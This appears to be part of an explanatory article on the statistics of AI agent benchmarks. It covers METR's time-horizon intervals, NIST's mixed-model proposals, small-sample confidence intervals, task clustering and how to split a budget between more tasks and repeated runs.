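The April critics took overlapping intervals to mean that METR couldn't tell models apart. METR's researcher disagreed, arguing that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for all models, so differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals are wide.

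Suppose one model has a horizon of 4 hours, with an interval of 2 to 8, and another has a horizon of 8 hours, with an interval of 4 to 16. Each estimate has a margin of a factor of 2. If r is the correlation between the two models' errors on a logarithmic scale, the margin on the ratio of their horizons is a factor of

**2^√(2 × (1 − r))**

| Correlation of the errors | 95% interval for the ratio |
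|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

The second model is significantly better if the correlation is above 0.5, although the separate intervals overlap from 4 to 8 hours whatever the correlation. A 20% lead would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.97. Kwa therefore wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

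High correlations are plausible when two models have similar horizons and strengths, because an unusually easy task or a wrong estimate of how long a task takes humans then affects both. The correlation is lower for models of very different ability.

It can also be low for neighbours in the ranking, as Opus 4.6 shows. On four machine-learning research tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. These tasks involve optimising a program or a model, which seems to be a particular strength of Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks.

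Removing the public tasks, including these four, changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but changed Opus 4.6's by 40%. Opus 4.6's published horizon is about 2.5 times Opus 4.5's. If Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed, removing the tasks would reduce that ratio to about 1.5, so comparing the two models would not cancel the error.

METR's published intervals can't show which case applies, because METR redraws the tasks separately for each model. An invented example with three redrawn suites illustrates what this loses:

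| Redrawn suite | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually hard tasks | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
| Ordinary tasks | 4 h | 8 h | 4 h |
| Unusually easy tasks | 8 h | 16 h | 16 h |

B and C both range from 4 to 16 hours, so their separate intervals would look identical. But only B is reliably better than A, because B's horizon is twice A's in every suite, while C's varies from equal to A's to four times as long.

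A joint redraw would preserve this information by applying each new set of tasks to both models and recording the ratio of their horizons. The evaluator would still redraw each model's attempts separately, because attempt noise isn't shared. The evaluator could also give each task a new human time in every repetition, using the same time for both models, so that the interval included error in the human times.

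METR's two statements about shared error differ in emphasis. Its researcher called differences between models generally significant, while Kwa wrote that the error bars for relative comparisons are only "a bit smaller". Both could be right if the first refers to models a year or more apart and the second to close competitors. Jointly resampling METR's public data would show how large a difference has to be to count as significant.

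### What METR says its results support

Kwa wrote that the important result was the rate of growth, not the exact horizon of any model. He had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The original measurements, from GPT-2 to o3, span almost 12 doublings. A factor-of-two error in either model's horizon would change that count by one, or about 9%. ErnestScribbler likewise found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

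Growth over a short period is much less certain. If horizons double every four months, a year contains only three doublings, and the same error would change the count by a third. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human time. ErnestScribbler suggests that the doubling time itself could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people.

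Even a well-measured trend can give a poor forecast. Kwa stood by the original paper's projection that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030, but by November 2026 that date already looked late. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167 requires about two doublings. Models would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 at the recent rate, or around the start of 2028 at the older rate of one doubling every six to seven months.

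The January note also warns against applying the horizons to other kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the time it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Readers may therefore learn little about such work from a time horizon.

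A 50% horizon of four hours also doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its four-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at such high success rates with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The rule of three gives the same number, since a model would have to pass all of 300 independent tasks to show that its failure rate is below 1%.

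## NIST's proposal for statistical models of evaluation results

Unlike METR, most evaluators don't say which errors their intervals cover. NIST proposed a general remedy in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and to match the interval to that choice.

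NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three sets of questions: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). None is an agent benchmark. The distinction between the two accuracies applies equally to agents, but some of the methods are harder to use on a suite of 66 or 89 long tasks.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the average result over all n questions. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. When each question has one pass-or-fail answer, this is the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion.

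Evaluators who collect several answers to each question can instead average the scores for each question, then take the mean of those averages. The standard error for benchmark accuracy then includes only the variation between attempts at the same question, while the standard error for generalized accuracy is clustered by question.

Keller and colleagues also propose a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions.

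NIST's summary of the report compares the estimators on GPQA-Diamond, where they gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than averages by question. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest.

To see how large such differences can be, suppose a model answers 70% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6.

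| Method | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, one answer per question | ±6.4 (correct value: ±4.0) | ±6.4 |
| Averages by question, eight answers each | ±1.4 | ±5.1 |

The simple average's interval is right for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it is too wide by a factor of

**1 / √(1 − intraclass correlation)**

which is 1.6 here and would be 2 at a correlation of 0.75. NIST calls these intervals under-confident. Critics of published scores mostly complain about missing or narrow error bars, so this is a useful corrective. The same thing happens with agents, as the two margins for a single run of Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified showed.

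NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose a second model scores 67% on the same 198 questions, again with eight answers each, and the two models' true success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.8. The margin of error on the first model's three-point lead is then about 2.0 points for these questions and 3.8 points for similar ones. The first model is better on this test, but its lead is too small to establish that it is better at science questions in general.

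### The terms of a mixed model

A simple mixed model for agents has this form:

**log-odds that agent m succeeds on task i = aₘ + uᵢ + vᵢₘ**

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of success, so they are zero at a 50% success rate and positive above it. The term aₘ is agent m's general ability. The term uᵢ raises or lowers every agent's log-odds on task i, depending on how easy the task is. The term vᵢₘ is agent m's particular strength or weakness on that task.

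The evaluator estimates each aₘ as a fixed number, but treats uᵢ and vᵢₘ as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide the curves are. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random terms. The evaluator calculates benchmark accuracy by averaging the predicted success rates over the tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy by averaging them over the whole bell curve.

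Suppose the ability term aₘ is 1.7 and the two task terms together have a standard deviation of 4. The agent succeeds 85% of the time on a task of average difficulty, but only 9% of the time on a task one standard deviation harder. Its generalized accuracy, the average over the whole curve, is about 65%. Converting aₘ alone into a percentage would give 85%, which is about 20 percentage points too high.

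In a paired comparison, uᵢ cancels from the difference in log-odds, and only vᵢₘ and attempt noise remain.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that task difficulty follows a bell curve. NIST acknowledges this and notes that evaluators can partly check the assumptions against the data. But no statistical model can show whether a benchmark's tasks happen to be easier than the average task of their kind, so any error from that remains.

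Agent suites may also fit the bell curve badly. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, faulty tests kept agents' success near zero on several tasks that were not especially hard. NIST suggests using the estimated difficulties to look for problematic questions, which would probably have flagged these tasks. An evaluator would still have to inspect them to rule out real difficulty. Task writers' difficulty labels may not help much. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

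The model also separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On Penguins, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on Formal Fallacies, but their success varied more from question to question. Repeating each question would therefore narrow the interval more for Formal Fallacies, while narrowing it for Penguins would mainly require more questions.

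### Intervals for small task sets

The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this margin on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where a model's true success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer questions.

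The problem is worst when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent's true success rate is 90% and it attempts 30 tasks once each, the usual interval contains the true rate only 81% of the time. An agent that fails at most one task gets an interval that is too short and too high.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate θ that satisfies

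**(observed rate − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / N**

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when an agent solves every task. In the 30-task example, it covers the true rate 97% of the time. The Bayesian alternative initially treats all success rates as equally likely. After S successes in N tasks, the success rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

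| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 of 89 | 55% to 75% | 55% to 74% | 55% to 74% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The choice of method makes little difference for a mid-range score on 89 tasks, but it matters a lot for tests with 20 tasks, misconduct rates near zero, and subsets of a benchmark.

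These intervals assume one result per task. For grouped results, such as several attempts at each task, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage. The simulation gave this method some advantage because the data came from the method's own model and starting assumptions. When Bowyer and colleagues generated success rates differently, the Bayesian intervals could be too wide on small sets, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual intervals.

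In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) likewise warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and adds that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples. His software does not compute any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says that Keller and colleagues restrict their analysis to pass-or-fail results and concede that very small benchmarks limit what any method of this type can do. Agent suites that award partial credit, such as SaaS-Bench, would need a different version of the model.

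### Dividing 400 attempts

An evaluator who can run only 400 attempts must choose between testing more tasks and making more attempts at each. The table shows this trade-off for the hypothetical agent that succeeds 65% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6. The last column gives the margin of error on its lead over a second agent, if both agents have the same variances and 400 attempts each, and their true success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8.

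| Design | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | Lead on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | ±3.0 | ±4.7 | ±4.8 |
| 100 tasks, four attempts each | ±3.0 | ±7.8 | ±6.2 |
| 40 tasks, ten attempts each | ±3.0 | ±11.8 | ±8.4 |

The margin of error for benchmark accuracy is the same in all three designs because it depends only on the total number of attempts, though each design measures accuracy on a different set of tasks. For generalized accuracy, the interval with 400 tasks is less than half as wide as with 40. Using more tasks narrows the interval less for paired comparisons.

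With one attempt per task, however, the evaluator can't separate attempt noise from differences between tasks. The true margin for benchmark accuracy is 3.0 points, but the evaluator can justify reporting only 4.7. Using 360 tasks and attempting 40 of them twice gives a rough estimate of the attempt noise, and raises the margin for generalized accuracy only from 4.7 to 4.9 points.

The comparison assumes that 400 suitable tasks already exist. If they don't, the best number of attempts at each task depends on the cost of making a new one:

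**attempts per task = √[ (W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt) ]**

W/B is two thirds for the invented agent. If a new task costs as much as 10 attempts, the evaluator should make two or three attempts at each task. If it costs as much as 100, about eight is best. Repeating each task several times can therefore save money for an organisation that, like METR, has to write its own tasks and pay people to attempt them. Someone running an existing benchmark gets the tasks for free and should normally use all of them before repeating any.

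### Tasks from the same source

Spreading attempts over more tasks improves precision less when the tasks resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recording how much scores varied, using the public results of 129 agents. The standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks came from the whole benchmark and 9.0 points when they came from only two of its 12 software projects, with 20 tasks from each. Scores from the two-project samples were about as precise as scores from 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

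The projects explain only about 3% of the variation in a typical agent's results, but even a weak correlation between tasks adds up when 20 come from the same project. By the clustering formula applied earlier to AA-Briefcase's scenarios, a correlation of 0.037 makes the standard error about 1.3 times as large, close to the measured increase. The effect is much larger when tasks are near-copies. On a set of maths problems generated from templates, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten.

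Resampling whole sources, as METR does with its roughly 80 task families, gives unreliable confidence intervals when there are only a few sources. In Qiu's test, nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two projects. They never covered it with one project, because resampling a single project always returns the same tasks.

Qiu instead estimated the resemblance from other agents' results. Using data from ten earlier submissions, Qiu predicted the increase in the standard deviation for a typical new one to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Widening the ordinary intervals by that estimate brought their coverage to 94% or 95%. Agent leaderboards that publish results for each task already have the data needed for this correction. The estimate is good for a typical agent, but individual agents varied considerably around it.

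### Draft guidance and the case for repeated runs

NIST is also preparing broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running the tests and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. The draft was apparently still the current version in July, when a best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, linked to it as a source on agent evaluations.

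Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the group that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, asks NIST to treat reliability as a goal separate from accuracy. NIST's draft presents the number of attempts per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement and uses five in its own work. It also asks evaluators to report how much results vary on each task and not to present a single run as proof of reliable ability.

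The budget calculation favours one attempt at each of as many tasks as possible, but this recommendation serves a different purpose. For example, one agent might always solve the same 65% of tasks, while another solves each task 65% of the time. Both would have the same expected score and margin of error in a single run, so one run isn't enough to tell them apart. A company could safely give the first agent the kinds of tasks it always solves, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

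Two attempts per task are enough to distinguish these extremes, because the first agent would never have mixed results and the second would have them on about 46% of tasks. Finer differences in reliability require more attempts. Requiring five runs in every evaluation would therefore be wasteful when the evaluator only wants to estimate average success, but any claim that an agent is dependable requires some repetition.

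The group also warns that grading errors can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent rightly confident in its solution will look overconfident. When the group removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all agents scored better at predicting their own success.

### Mixed models applied to agents

Some researchers already use mixed models to evaluate AI systems. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one, with a separate term for each prompt, to analyse repeated answers with and without web search. The prompts were not agent tasks. Terminal-Bench, Anthropic and METR report standard errors or intervals from other methods.

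The most extensive application to agents is by Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks and extended the model to include scaffolds:

**log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)**

Each term in brackets is an effect specific to a combination; the last, for example, is how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold. Because evaluators had rarely repeated the same task with the same model and scaffold, Hardy and colleagues could not separate effects specific to all three from attempt noise.

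They then calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of model and scaffold together, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models alone.

More tasks can't close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

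**model variance / (model variance + model-scaffold variance / number of scaffolds)**

If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. In their data, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator with money left after running such a benchmark would do better to spend it on another scaffold than on more tasks.

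The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Reliability depends on how much the entrants differ, so a ranking that includes very weak and very strong agents can be highly reliable even if the top five are indistinguishable.

Hardy and colleagues found that claims about agents' ability across many kinds of work benefit more from adding benchmarks than from adding tasks within a benchmark. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would have given a reliability of about 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

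### Whether there is a population to generalize to

Few benchmarks are random samples from a defined population of tasks, so one can object that there is nothing to generalize to. The objection is serious because generalized accuracy depends on the population. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts at one kind of task and 80% at another. If the first kind makes up three quarters of the population, the agent's generalized accuracy is 35%. If it makes up one quarter, the same agent's generalized accuracy is 65%. A confidence interval can't show which mix is right for a given user.

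A developer who rejects the idea that a benchmark represents a larger population of tasks can still report benchmark accuracy with its narrower interval, but cannot then claim that the agent is better at programming.

A more modest definition is often enough, namely the tasks the same developers would produce if they repeated their procedure. Hardy and colleagues similarly limit their conclusions to tasks and scaffolds like those in their data, and warn that this doesn't make a benchmark representative of all real uses.

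Developers could test this definition by building a second set of tasks in the same way. If the invented agent made five attempts at each task in two sets of 89, its scores on the two sets should differ by less than about 12 points 95% of the time. New versions of benchmarks rarely provide such a test, because developers usually make the new tasks harder on purpose, as Terminal-Bench's developers did for version 3.0.
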